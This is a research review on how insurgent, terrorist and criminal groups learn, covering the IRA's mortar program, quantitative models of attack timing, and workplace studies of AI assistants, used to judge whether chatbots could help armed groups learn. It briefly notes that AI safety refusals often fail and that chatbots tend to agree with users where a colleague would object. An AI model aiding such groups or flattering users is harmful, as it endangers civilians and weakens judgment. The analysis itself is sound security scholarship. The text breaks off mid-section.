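# AI assistants and organizational learning in insurgent, terrorist and criminal groups

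## What does it mean for an armed group to learn?

An armed group is an organization outside the state, such as an insurgency, terrorist group or drug cartel, that uses violence against the state or civilians. These groups want different things, but police, soldiers and intelligence services hunt the members of all of them, and a method that worked last year may fail this year because the other side has caught on to it. To survive, a group has to keep adjusting. Its members try something, work out why it went well or badly, tell others and remember the lesson. Terrorism researchers call this organizational learning, an idea they borrowed from the study of businesses. With the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT, they now also ask whether AI assistants help armed groups learn faster or forget less.

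The terrorism scholar David Rapoport remarked in 1992 that nearly 90 percent of terrorist groups lasted less than a year. Clarke (2022), in *Using the McKinsey 7S Framework to Assess Al-Qaeda Over Three Decades*, contrasts that figure with al-Qaeda, which has survived two decades of American efforts to destroy it. Money, luck and popular support also help explain which groups last, so survival alone does not prove that a group learns well.

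### One member's learning and the group's

Organizational learning is a lasting change in what a group can do or how it acts, based on its own experience or someone else's. It depends on individuals learning, but it is more than the sum of what they know. In the 1950s Seán Mac Stíofáin, later chief of staff of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), was imprisoned in London with Cypriot guerrillas and set out to learn all he could from them. Louise Kettle and Andrew Mumford cite him in *Terrorist Learning* as an example of an individual learner. His knowledge would have been lost if he had died in prison, and it could become the IRA's only when other members were able to use it without him.

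The fullest study of the subject, RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (Brian Jackson and colleagues, 2005), rests on that distinction. It defines knowledge as organizational when the group no longer depends on particular people to use it. The study was written for the research arm of the US Justice Department and draws on published sources and interviews with police and intelligence officers who had dealt with the groups. Its five case studies cover the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, Hizballah in Lebanon, the Southeast Asian network Jemaah Islamiyah, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the radical environmentalists of the Earth and Animal Liberation Fronts.

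The RAND team counted a change as learning only if it lasts, somebody in the group intended it at some point, and it benefits the group. Kettle and Mumford object to the last condition, because a group that draws the wrong lesson from a failure has still learned something. This objection seems right, and it matters more when the advice comes from an AI assistant, which can be wrong. They also object to treating change as the mark of learning, since a lesson may confirm what a group already does. That is sound in theory but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely see a lesson that changes nothing. It therefore makes sense to require that a change last, but not that it be an improvement.

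### One lesson, four steps

The RAND model, which comes from management research, divides learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. The steps need not come in that order, but a group has to manage all four for the organization itself to learn. RAND's running example is the Provisional IRA's adoption of the mortar.

The Provisional IRA formed in late 1969 and fought British rule in Northern Ireland for almost three decades. Early in the campaign, the security forces strengthened their bases and police stations, making them harder to attack with the group's preferred weapons. The group decided to use mortars and to make them itself, although it could have tried the international arms market.

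The Provisionals first acquired knowledge from outside the group, reportedly from military reference books. Groups can also learn by watching other groups, cooperating with them or recruiting an expert. Small organizations rely on outside sources because their own members seldom have the knowledge they need. After their first attacks, the Provisionals could also learn from their own failures. Early shells fell far off course, some in residential areas and on schools, where they killed and maimed civilians. Some of the weapons killed the members trying to fire them.

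The group could not learn from those failures until somebody worked out what they meant. Interpretation includes judging whether current methods work, whether a new one would help, whether the group could manage it, and which old routines to drop. It takes relevant expertise, time to think, and a willingness to admit that an approach is failing. The members who carried out attacks could judge their own tactics and adjust them on the spot, but working out why a device had failed could require the group's engineers.

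The information therefore had to be distributed. Reports went from the people who used the weapons to the people who built them, and improved models and know-how came back. Wide distribution helps a group because more people look at each problem and fewer lessons are lost when the group loses a member. But it gives the police more messages to intercept and an informer more to give away, so every lesson a clandestine organization shares carries a security risk that a company does not face in the same way. The Provisionals were also less unified than their military ranks suggested. In the early years, local units often made operational decisions with hardly any input from the leadership.

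Storage keeps a lesson available. New groups keep nearly everything in members' heads, where it is most easily lost. Established ones also use manuals, training, specialized units, rituals and slang, or leave knowledge with allies. Two arrests suggest how much the choice of storage matters. Gabriel Cleary, the Provisionals' director of engineering, went to prison for five years after a failed attempt to import arms in 1987, and the group kept introducing better mortars without him. The group also relied on an American engineer to develop missiles against helicopters. When the authorities arrested the engineer before the work was complete, the group lost the early results. The comparison is imperfect because the mortar program was mature and the missile program was not, but maturity depends partly on how many people know the work.

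By the end of its campaign, the group had fired mortars at the prime minister's residence in Downing Street, at Heathrow Airport and at the police station in Newry, where it killed nine officers.

Some of this sequence is inferred. The RAND researchers write only that technical reports "probably had to be transferred" to the engineers. Across all five cases, the researchers found much published material on how groups gather knowledge and very little on how they decide whether something has worked. Outsiders know least about this second step, which may be the most important.

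Kettle and Mumford propose a revised model that merges acquisition and interpretation into one step, identification, because they consider the two inextricable. They also add a separate step for putting a lesson into practice. The merger is reasonable for a human learner, since an engineer interprets a manual while reading it. But the older division is more useful when a machine does part of the work, because the machine may find a fact while a person has to decide what it means for a particular group in a particular place.

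### Plans and practice

The reference books gave the Provisionals explicit knowledge, which can be recorded in blueprints, manuals and photographs and may be passed on just by handing over a book. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, such as an experienced planner's sense that an operation is about to go wrong. Learning it often requires meeting an expert face to face. Michael Kenney, who studies drug traffickers and militants, makes a similar distinction between the Greek terms *techne*, for what people can learn by study, and *metis*, for what they learn by doing.

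Most activities need both explicit and tacit knowledge. The Provisional IRA got hold of plans early, but it learned to build working weapons and use them consistently through a long run of failures and corrections. According to RAND, explicit knowledge is usually just the start. A group that has the manual may still be a long way from having the capability.

In the 1980s, the travel writer William Dalrymple visited a jungle camp of the Tamil Tigers, who fought the government of Sri Lanka. A commander told him that members had to watch war films three times a week and often consulted *Predator* and *Rambo* before planning ambushes. He said that none of them were trained soldiers and that they had learned all they knew from films. Kettle and Mumford cite this as informal learning, in contrast to a formal text like the IRA's *Green Book*, which set out rules of conduct and the movement's view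 of Irish history. The commander's account is hard to accept entirely. According to the RAND study, the Tigers also reportedly held reviews after their successes and failures, and these seem a likelier source of their skill than films.

An organization can turn some tacit knowledge into text by having its experts explain what they do and having someone write it down. Few clandestine groups have the time or staff for this.

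### Changing a tactic, questioning a strategy

When the Provisional IRA took up mortars, it changed its methods a great deal but kept the same aims. In the 1970s, the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this single-loop learning. They defined learning as detecting and correcting error, where an error is a mismatch between what an organization intended and what happened. In single-loop learning, the organization corrects its methods but keeps its goals and norms. In double-loop learning, it also asks whether those goals and norms were right. Goerzig (2019), in *Deradicalization through Double-Loop Learning*, describes the contrast as "doing the things right" versus "doing the right things".

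Goerzig studies the Gamaa Islamiya, an Egyptian Islamist group that emerged in the 1970s. In July 1997 its imprisoned leaders declared a unilateral ceasefire. Over the following years they concluded that their violent campaign had rested on a misreading of religious texts and had failed to achieve its own goals, and they published books to explain why. A fifth book, from 2004, criticized al-Qaeda. Goerzig treats al-Qaeda as a single-loop learner by comparison, meaning that it adjusts its methods without reconsidering whether the struggle makes sense.

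The ceasefire also shows what happens when a lesson does not spread through a group. Leaders abroad and outside prison had not approved it, and in November 1997 members acting on orders from the year before killed more than 60 civilians at Luxor. The leaders inside and outside Egypt did not jointly back the ceasefire until March 1999.

Goerzig relies on the group's own books and on interviews with its members, but leaders who make peace from prison have reason to describe a defeat as a change of heart. She argues that the difference between the two matters less than it seems, because starting to judge violence by its results is itself a deep change for a movement that once held extreme views.

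Scholars disagree about whether al-Qaeda can change that deeply. Fürstenberg and Görzig (2020), in *Learning in a Double Loop* (Görzig is the same scholar, under the German spelling), dispute the common view that jihadists learn tactically but cannot question the assumptions behind their struggle. They trace al-Qaeda's strategy through to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian faction that broke away from it. Carenzi (2020), in *A Downward Scale Shift*, likewise describes HTS as adopting an increasingly local strategy, a real departure for a former branch of a global movement. In December 2024 HTS led the offensive that brought down the Syrian government.

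Argyris and Schön thought double-loop learning was rare even in ordinary organizations, and they attributed this to a dilemma members face more than to a lack of information. A member who notices a deep error must either break an unspoken rule by pointing it out or let the error continue. Often members can't discuss the rule either. Speaking up must be harder still in an armed group, where dissent can look like treason.

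### Most groups copy what already works

The Provisionals and the other four groups in the RAND study were unusual, because the researchers chose all five for their reputation for innovation. In a footnote they list some poor learners for contrast. The Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members, lasted only two years because it never learned how to carry on after its leaders were captured. Black Star in Greece used the same two simple methods of attack throughout and showed no interest in others.

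CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a research institute in Washington, places most terrorist groups nearer to Black Star than to the Provisionals. They work with little money and under constant pressure, and a failed experiment can expose a network or waste months of effort. Testing anything new also raises the risk of detection. So they prefer cheap, proven methods and adopt technology that businesses, states or the general public already use. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. That figure somewhat overstates the stagnation, since an improved bomb still counts as a bomb, but the pattern is clear enough. The September 11 attacks fit it too, since the hijackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

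Innovation can also kill a group's own members. Mumford (2015), in *How Terrorist Groups 'Learn'*, reports research by Paul Gill which found that fear for members' safety held back the Provisional IRA's experiments with explosives. One safer design met resistance because it required a household item that members refused to keep at home, both because of their Catholic beliefs and because they feared how their wives and mothers would react.

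A few groups learn fast. Zimmerman (2018), in *Terrorism, Tactics, and Transformation*, describes the Islamic State and al-Qaeda as adapting at every level of war, from weapons to strategy, often with goods that anyone can buy. Circumstances partly explain why some groups learn faster than others. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How Terrorist Groups Learn* (2019) treats a group's environment as one of the strongest influences on its will and capacity to learn, and argues that al-Qaeda benefited while Western forces concentrated on the Islamic State. A group with territory and some peace can train people and experiment, while one on the run mostly copies others.

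### Where an AI assistant could come in

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to respond to requests in ordinary language. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent also carries out tasks on a computer, such as searching the web, writing documents or running other software. AI assistants are an obvious choice for groups that adopt cheap, widely available tools.

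AI assistants could affect all four steps of learning, though unevenly. In acquisition, the gain is mostly convenience. Much of the relevant information is already online, as CSIS points out, but AI lets a user organize it and fit it to a particular problem more quickly. That helps much more with explicit knowledge than with tacit knowledge.

Interpretation may matter more. The Provisionals needed engineers to interpret their failures, and most groups have none. When a user describes a problem, an assistant can offer possible causes and suggestions, and the CSIS brief lists this among the things AI can help with. But the assistant has only the user's description. If that is wrong, the advice may be wrong too, and a group without its own expert has nobody to notice the mistake. AI companies also build assistants to refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals often work less well than their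 designers hope.

An assistant can help distribute a lesson by translating it or rewriting it for people who were not there, but the group must still choose between sharing and secrecy. It can also help store lessons by making writing less work, and writing was the laborious part of turning experience into something others could follow. Some of the skill will always be missing from the text, and the group's enemies may obtain a written record. The RAND researchers observe that outsiders know armed groups write manuals because the authorities have seized them.

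An assistant seems least likely to help with double-loop learning, since fear of one another stops members from questioning the strategy. It also can't supply trust, coordination or practical experience, which is why CSIS expects a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers and no wave of sophisticated attacks. Its brief recommends reassessing this forecast regularly as AI improves.

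Any effect on learning should show up in three outcomes. The first is retention, meaning whether a lesson stays available after the people who learned it have died, been imprisoned or left. The second is diffusion, the spread of a lesson from one cell or group to others. The third is speed of adaptation, which is only meaningful relative to the opponent's, because security forces also learn and can use the same assistants. The Provisional IRA spent years in such a contest over remotely detonated bombs. The security forces would find a countermeasure, the group's engineers would look for a way around it, and the cycle would repeat.

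## Do armed groups improve with experience, and can it be measured?

The five groups in the RAND study got better at what they did, but RAND chose them for that reason. To find out whether armed groups in general improve, researchers need something they can count across hundreds of groups. One model comes from manufacturing, where the engineer T. P. Wright showed in 1936 that airplanes became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. Researchers have since found similar learning curves in many kinds of work. These curves usually follow a power law, in which the time or cost of the next repetition falls by the same percentage each time the total number of repetitions doubles.

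Armed groups do not publish their costs, but outsiders can see when attacks happen and how many people they kill or wound. Researchers have therefore measured the time between attacks. Three studies found that this time gets shorter as a group carries out more attacks, but the researchers disagree about why. The cause matters for AI assistants, because a tool that speeds up learning makes little difference if groups attack more often only because they have more members.

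### Fatal days in Afghanistan and Iraq

A team led by the physicist Neil Johnson argued in *Science* that the time between the first fatal attacks in a place is a strong indicator of how fast later ones will come (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011). They had explained the method in a preprint earlier that year, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011).

The preprint uses a public record of deaths among the American-led coalition in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province, the team listed the "fatal days", meaning days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and numbered the gaps between them. They then fitted this formula:

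τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first gap, in days, τₙ is the nth gap, and b sets how fast the gaps shrink. If b is 0, the gaps stay the same. If b is 0.5, each doubling of n shortens the gap by about 29 percent, and if b is 1, each doubling halves it. A negative b means fatal days are becoming rarer.

The provinces differed greatly in terrain, tribes and number of deaths, yet their values of b and τ₁ fell close to a single line: the longer the first gap, the faster the later gaps shrank. A province whose first two fatal days were 100 days apart would have a b of about 0.57, so its tenth gap would be about 27 days and its hundredth about a week. Using only the first gap, the team estimated the later fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, some of them years ahead, and came surprisingly close. Part of this pattern may come from the fitting itself. When points are widely scattered, a curve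 that starts too high must also fall too steeply to pass through them, so τ₁ and b rise together.

To explain the pattern, Johnson and colleagues used the Red Queen, a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Biologists use her as a symbol of evolutionary arms races. Here the insurgents are the Red Queen and the coalition is a Blue King. Her lead over him grows when the insurgents adapt and shrinks when the coalition does. Because nobody can trace every cause, the team treated each change as a coin toss that adds one to the lead or subtracts one. After n tosses, the typical distance from the starting point is proportional to the square root of n. If fatal days come at a rate proportional to the lead, the gaps between them shrink as n^(−0.5).

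The observed values of b were indeed scattered around 0.5. If the coalition never adapted, the lead would grow at every step and b would be 1. If the coalition answered every advance almost at once, b would be close to 0. The theory would also explain why only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve, since the coin tosses would have favored the coalition in the other half. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies the same formula to drone strikes, where the state is the attacker, and again treats b = 0 as a race between equals.

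This model puts the adaptation race into mathematics, but its good fit is weak evidence of learning. In the coin-toss version, nobody learns anything, and insurgents in half the provinces pull ahead by luck. The team acknowledged that the mathematics is the same whether insurgents lead through luck or clever tactics. Johnson (2011) went further that September in a reply to critics, *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, writing that gaps between attacks might shrink because insurgents learn or recruit, or because the coalition does something different or withdraws troops. He wrote that he had deliberately called the pattern a "progress curve" to avoid tying it to learning.

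A bigger problem is that the *Science* paper counted only fatal roadside bomb attacks. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, compared the paper's data with military totals. The paper covered about 440 fatal attacks in Afghanistan, about 2 percent of the 21,000 or more bombs that the coalition had recorded as exploded or found. For Iraq it covered about 1,200 of 86,000, or 1.4 percent.

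The team left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day and produced a flat curve. But a factory's learning curve counts every unit, including the faulty ones. Fatal days can become more frequent because insurgents plant more bombs or because each bomb is more likely to kill. Only the second is an improvement in skill, and a count of fatal days doesn't separate the two. The team also treated each province as the learner, although several groups may fight in one province and one group may fight in many.

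The Monkey Cage also complained that the theory left out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for, and that the team had hardly tested rival explanations. Another blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, objected that the *Science* paper offered only one example of a prediction and no proper test on data held back from the fit. The preprint does somewhat better, since the team left each province out when estimating its curve, but it shows results for only three provinces.

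The best evidence that the coalition's behavior mattered comes from Iraq, where the gaps between fatal days stopped shrinking and began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. More soldiers meant more targets, so if the number of targets had driven the pattern, fatal days should have become more common.

### More cells or better ones?

Clauset and Gleditsch argue in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009, final version 2012) that a group can also attack more often without getting any better at it. They compare a terrorist group to a factory that reinvests its profits in new production lines.

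Their model starts with one cell that plans an attack. The attack attracts attention and recruits, and the recruits form new cells that plan attacks of their own. Suppose that planning always takes 100 days and that each attack brings in enough people for one more cell. One cell attacks every 100 days, two cells together attack every 50 days on average, and ten cells every 10 days. From outside, the group seems to have become ten times faster, although each cell still takes 100 days to plan an attack. In 10,000 simulated groups, the gap between attacks shrank in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of attacks so far, whatever the rate of recruitment.

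Clauset and Gleditsch tested this on a database of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2008, which linked 10,335 attacks to 910 groups. The median gap between attacks fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by the twelfth and 21 by the twenty-fifth. They fitted a power law with an exponent, β, of 1.0 ± 0.1, which matches the simulation almost exactly. β plays the same role as Johnson's b.

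They also found that the number of people killed per attack did not rise with experience, as it should have if experience made groups more skilled at killing. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed 5.1. Experienced groups killed more people overall because they attacked more often. Small, new groups were as likely as large, old ones to carry out an extremely deadly attack.

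Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that learning matters less than growth. They reason that if members also became more efficient as a group grew, the gaps between attacks should shrink faster than recruitment alone would make them, and β should exceed 1. This assumes that each attack brings in the same number of new fighters. If recruitment slows as a group ages while its members become more efficient, the two effects could also produce a β of 1.0. Religious groups had a β of 1.7 ± 0.5, which by the same logic leaves room for learning. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute this to rapid growth, but they had no record of these groups growing.

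Information on group size was limited. Experts had estimated only the largest size that each of 381 groups reached between 1998 and 2005, to the nearest factor of ten, and just 80 of those groups had carried out the two deadly attacks needed to measure the gap between them. Among those 80, larger groups had shorter gaps, and predicting a group's size class from its attack record was right for 59 percent of groups, against 44 percent for always guessing the most common class. This supports the claim that larger groups attack more often, but it doesn't show that any single group sped up as it grew.

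Part of the fall in the median gap is probably also due to which groups survive. The 124-day figure includes every group with at least two attacks, many of which soon disappeared. The 21-day figure includes only groups that lasted, and they may have been quicker from the beginning. Fewer than a quarter of the 910 groups got past ten attacks. Survival can't explain the whole trend, because Clauset and Gleditsch found no group that gradually slowed down. The four most active groups (FARC in Colombia, the Taliban, the Basque group ETA, and Hamas) also sped up, from a median gap of 433 days at the start to four days at the end, though the most active groups are by definition the ones that sped up.

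Johnson rejected the growth theory as too narrow. Nobody has reliable counts of insurgents in each Afghan province, so nobody can check whether their numbers drove the attacks there. Those numbers also can't explain soldiers' deaths on their own, because even a large force will kill no soldiers if the soldiers never leave their base. Clauset and Gleditsch replied that the Red Queen theory is hard to test, because Johnson's team never specified which real events move the lead up or down. Both criticisms are fair. Johnson's theory allows for almost any cause, while the growth theory names one cause that Clauset and Gleditsch could measure only roughly. Neither study measured learning or can rule it out.

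The finding on severity is the strongest evidence against learning, but it also has another possible explanation. Clauset and Gleditsch deliberately left the state's response out of their model. As a group gains experience, so do the police, who protect the most likely targets. A steady number of deaths per attack might mean that groups learn nothing about killing, or that they learn just enough to keep up with the police. Deaths per attack also don't reflect many kinds of improvement. If a group built a mortar that no longer killed the people firing it, for example, the count of victims would hardly change.

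Clauset and Gleditsch thought terrorism, unlike factory goods, could not be mass-produced because people have to plan each attack around a particular target and place. They expected this to hold even for cyberattacks, unless general artificial intelligence advanced. AI agents have since begun to do some of the work in cyberattacks. If labor limits a group, software that replaces members could matter more than software that teaches them. So far this applies mainly to attacks on computers, since software cannot replace a person who has to be physically present.

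### How much does a group need to remember?

Neither theory explains why some groups get better after failing and others don't. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*. They used data on 776,721 grant applications by 139,091 scientists to the US National Institutes of Health, the founders and directors of 58,111 startups, and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2017. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person and as a failure otherwise. They used the number of people wounded to judge whether a failed attack was better or worse than the one before.

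Luck alone could not explain the results. If each attempt depended only on chance, late failures would be no better than early ones, but they were better in all three fields, though only marginally for startups. Steady learning could not explain the results either, because groups that learn steadily should succeed fairly soon, and the strings of failures were longer than even chance would produce.

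The team therefore built a model between the two. Each attempt consists of many components. A grant application, for instance, has a budget, a data plan and preliminary results. Each component has a score between 0 and 1. When people try again, they go through the components one at a time and look at the best version among their last k attempts, whose score is x*. They can reuse that version, which takes no time. Or they can make a new one, which takes one unit of time and gets a random score that may be better or worse. The chance that they make a new one is

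p = (1 − x*)^α

People usually replace bad components and keep good ones. The number α, which is fixed for each person or group, describes how readily they leave a good component alone. With α = 0.5, an applicant whose best budget scores 0.75 rewrites it half the time, and one whose best budget scores 0.99 rewrites it one time in ten.

Everything else depends on k, the number of past attempts a person draws on. It seems natural that a slightly longer memory would bring slightly faster progress. In the model, progress instead starts abruptly at a threshold:

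k* = 1/α

Below k*, attempts soon stop getting better or faster. Above it, the time needed for the nth attempt falls as n^(−γ), where γ rises with k until k reaches k* + 1. From then on it stays at

γ = α/(α + 1)

no matter how much more the person remembers.

For the applicant with α = 0.5, k* is 2. Suppose this applicant has written an excellent budget that scores 0.99. If the applicant remembers only the last attempt, a single rewrite is enough to lose the budget. This happens one time in ten, so the applications never improve for long. If the applicant remembers three attempts, they lose the budget only after three rewrites in a row, a chance of about one in a thousand. The chance of writing an even better budget is the same, since the applicant rewrites it one time in ten and one rewrite in a hundred scores above 0.99. With a memory longer than three attempts, the applicant is much more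 likely to replace a good component with a better one than to forget it, so the extra memory does not speed up progress.

An applicant who remembers only one attempt therefore stagnates, and remembering three works as well as remembering all of them. Remembering two puts the applicant exactly on the threshold, where γ is still 0. With three or more, γ is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the eighth attempt takes about half as long as the first (8^(−1/3) = 1/2). The formula is an approximation that improves as the number of attempts grows. Its exponent of one third is close to the 0.361 that Yin and colleagues measured for scientists who eventually won a grant.

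If this is right, better memory matters greatly to a group near the threshold and hardly at all to one above it. Software that let a group remember three past attempts instead of one could turn repeated failure into steady improvement, but extending its memory from three to thirty would leave the pace of improvement unchanged. Groups that lose nearly everything between attempts, for instance because the police keep arresting the people who planned the last one, would gain most. An established group with trainers and manuals would gain little.

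Memory alone isn't enough, though. Yin and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which people remember past attempts but ignore a component's score when choosing whether to reuse it, and neither quality nor speed improved. Records don't help a group that can't tell which parts of its last attempt worked, and the RAND researchers found less evidence about this evaluation step than about any other.

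### Testing the model on terrorist groups

The model implies that two groups can start out alike and end up very different, and the data fit this. Groups that eventually killed someone and groups that never did were about equally common, failed about the same number of times in a row, and wounded similar numbers of people in their first attacks. But the eventual killers wounded more people in their second attack than in their first, and the time between their attacks shrank. The others showed neither change.

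Yin and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Clauset and Gleditsch's finding that attacks do not become deadlier with experience. Both can be true if groups learn mostly at the beginning. Yin and colleagues follow a group through a run of attacks that kill nobody, while Clauset and Gleditsch measure severity from the first deadly attack onward. A group may learn how to kill and then improve little. If so, an assistant that helps beginners matters more than one that helps veterans, as CSIS also expects.

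For terrorism, however, the evidence is thinner than one would expect from a dataset of 170,350 attacks. Few groups fail many times and keep trying, so Yin and colleagues could follow the gaps only as far as n = 4. The difference in timing between the two kinds of group at n = 2 had a p-value of 0.0499, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. The exponent γ was 0.668 ± 0.143 when the team pooled the successful groups, but 0.414 ± 0.171 when they compared each group only with itself. The drop is within the margin of error, but it would be expected if some of the apparent speeding up came from differences between groups. Clauset and Gleditsch's β may have the same flaw, since they did not compare each group only with itself.

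Working backwards through the formula gives a rough idea of how much memory an armed group needs. An exponent of 0.668 corresponds to an α of about 2, and 0.414 to about 0.7. A group would then get the full benefit from remembering only two or three past attempts. But this assumes that the successful groups were already above the upper threshold, and nobody observed what they remembered. Yin and colleagues inferred memory from the gaps between attacks. Growth could also shorten those gaps, as Clauset and Gleditsch would point out, although it less easily explains why groups with similar first attacks diverged so soon.

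Counting an attack that kills nobody as a failure is also doubtful, because many groups carry out attacks that are not meant to kill. Of the 311 attacks by ETA in Clauset and Gleditsch's data, 261 killed nobody, and probably not all of them were failed attempts to kill. Yin and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at assassinations, assaults and bombings, but bombings are not always meant to kill either.

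The record of failures is also incomplete. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019) explain in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* that the Global Terrorism Database, which Yin and colleagues used, draws on news articles, court reports and similar sources. A bomb that fizzles in a field may never appear in any of them, especially if the group behind it is new and unknown. Plots abandoned at the planning stage are even harder to find. A beginner might learn the most from these attempts, and without them a group's second or third recorded failure may actually be its tenth.

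Some armed groups fail in a way the model does not describe. In the model, those who stagnate change too much, throwing away good components and starting again. The Greek group Black Star had the opposite problem. It never tried new methods, so remembering more of its past attempts would not have helped.

### When the other side learns too

Yin and colleagues note that their model omits, among other things, the decay of knowledge, its transfer between people and learning from others. Omitting learning from others is a serious limitation for armed groups, most of which copy what already works. The model gives every new component a random score, but a group that borrows a proven method starts with a high score and skips much of the trial and error, so its own memory matters less.

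The model also simplifies forgetting. People in it always remember their last k attempts perfectly, whereas an armed group can lose its most recent lessons in a single raid and keep the older ones. The team also tested a memory that lasts for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of attempts, and found the same threshold. But time in that version passes only while somebody is making a new component, so a group that spent a year in hiding would forget nothing.

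The model's most important omission is the opponent. A component that scores 0.9 keeps that score forever. This is reasonable for a grant application, because reviewers do not study a scientist's budget in order to defeat it. Police do study an armed group's methods, so a group that always went back to its best past version of a component might be reusing the one police know best. A longer memory could even slow such a group down, unless someone in it keeps revising the scores. An AI assistant could easily store every old lesson, but it could identify an outdated one only if the group had noticed and recorded the change, or if the news had reached a source the assistant could read.

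## What do AI assistants do for learning in ordinary organizations?

Economists have compared workers in companies who were given AI assistants with workers who were not, a comparison nobody can make among terrorist cells. Customer support centers are a useful place to start because, like armed groups, they keep losing people. By industry estimates, about 60 percent of their workers leave each year and take what they have learned with them.

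### Copying the best workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American software company. Most were in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from small businesses in text chats that typically lasted about 40 minutes. Starting mainly in the fall of 2020, the company gave 1,636 of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model several generations behind today's. Because the company had only two trainers and a limited budget, members of the same team got access at different times or not at all. This allowed the study to compare workers who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet.

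On average, access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36 percent more per hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

The company recorded failures as well as successes, so the study also produced the kind of learning curve that researchers have struggled to draw for armed groups. New workers without the assistant solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months.

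The developers trained the assistant on past chats labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think it passed on the habits of the best workers, such as asking more questions before offering a solution. The evidence for this is indirect. Once workers had the assistant, the messages of the less skilled became more similar to those of the most skilled, but a change in the mix of customers' questions could also explain this. Productivity rose by close to 25 percent among workers who followed the suggestions most closely and by 10 percent among those who followed them least, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

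The assistant sometimes went down for minutes or hours, which made it possible to test whether the workers themselves had learned anything. During these outages, people who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they got access. The effect was small if the outage came one month after they got access and clear if it came after three months. Workers who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no gain. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), concludes that the system helped workers learn and retain answers. That is plausible, but outages were rare, and for those hours the researchers knew only how long a chat lasted, not whether the worker had solved the problem.

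*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 5,940 first-year support workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them received AI suggestions about what was wrong with an order and how to fix it. Workers with access identified the problem 8 percent faster, but this took only about five seconds off an average chat of nearly eight minutes. They used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats, and the effect of using them was about four times as large as the effect of having access.

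Customers gave slightly higher ratings to Alibaba workers who had access to the AI assistant. But access made no difference to how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which they did after 38 percent of all chats. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back, apparently because these workers spent longer away in other chats. If Alibaba had looked only at speed and ratings, it would have concluded that its staff had become better at solving problems.

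### A chatbot in place of a colleague

The software company's assistant drew on the company's own archive, but a general chatbot can help people without one. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested this on 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a household and personal care company. In mid-2024, each of them spent a day developing a proposal for a real need in their part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot running on GPT-4. Each pair had one technical and one commercial specialist. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

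Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A gain of 0.37 would put an average proposal ahead of roughly 64 percent of those by people working alone without AI. Once a person had the chatbot, a human partner added almost nothing to the average score. However, pairs with AI had the largest share of outstanding proposals, with about 15 percent of theirs ranking in the top tenth, compared with 6 percent for people working alone without AI.

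The chatbot also made up for inexperience. Among employees who rarely worked on new products, pairs without AI did no better than individuals without it, but individuals with the chatbot did 0.32 standard deviations better. Technical and commercial staff tended to propose ideas from their own fields when they worked without AI, but both groups proposed a similar mix of technical and commercial ideas when they had it.

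These results are relevant to small armed groups, which often lack specialists. But the experiment lasted one day and measured the quality of written proposals, so it doesn't show whether the proposals would have worked or whether participants learned anything lasting.

AI helped less with judgment. Everyone drafted five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37 percent of the time, though some may not have asked the chatbot to help them choose. Participants with AI still wrote better proposals because they started with better ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that chatbots tend to agree with users where a colleague might object. If so, an assistant could weaken evaluation, which a group needs in order to learn from failure.

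### Getting know-how into writing

To retain knowledge, an organization has to capture its experts' tacit knowledge before they leave. Doing better work with an AI assistant does not by itself help with this.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to do this with math tutors. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 real exchanges in which a child had made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to write down the steps that experts follow. They then recruited people who had never tutored math and gave them either this guide, a guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, or no guide.

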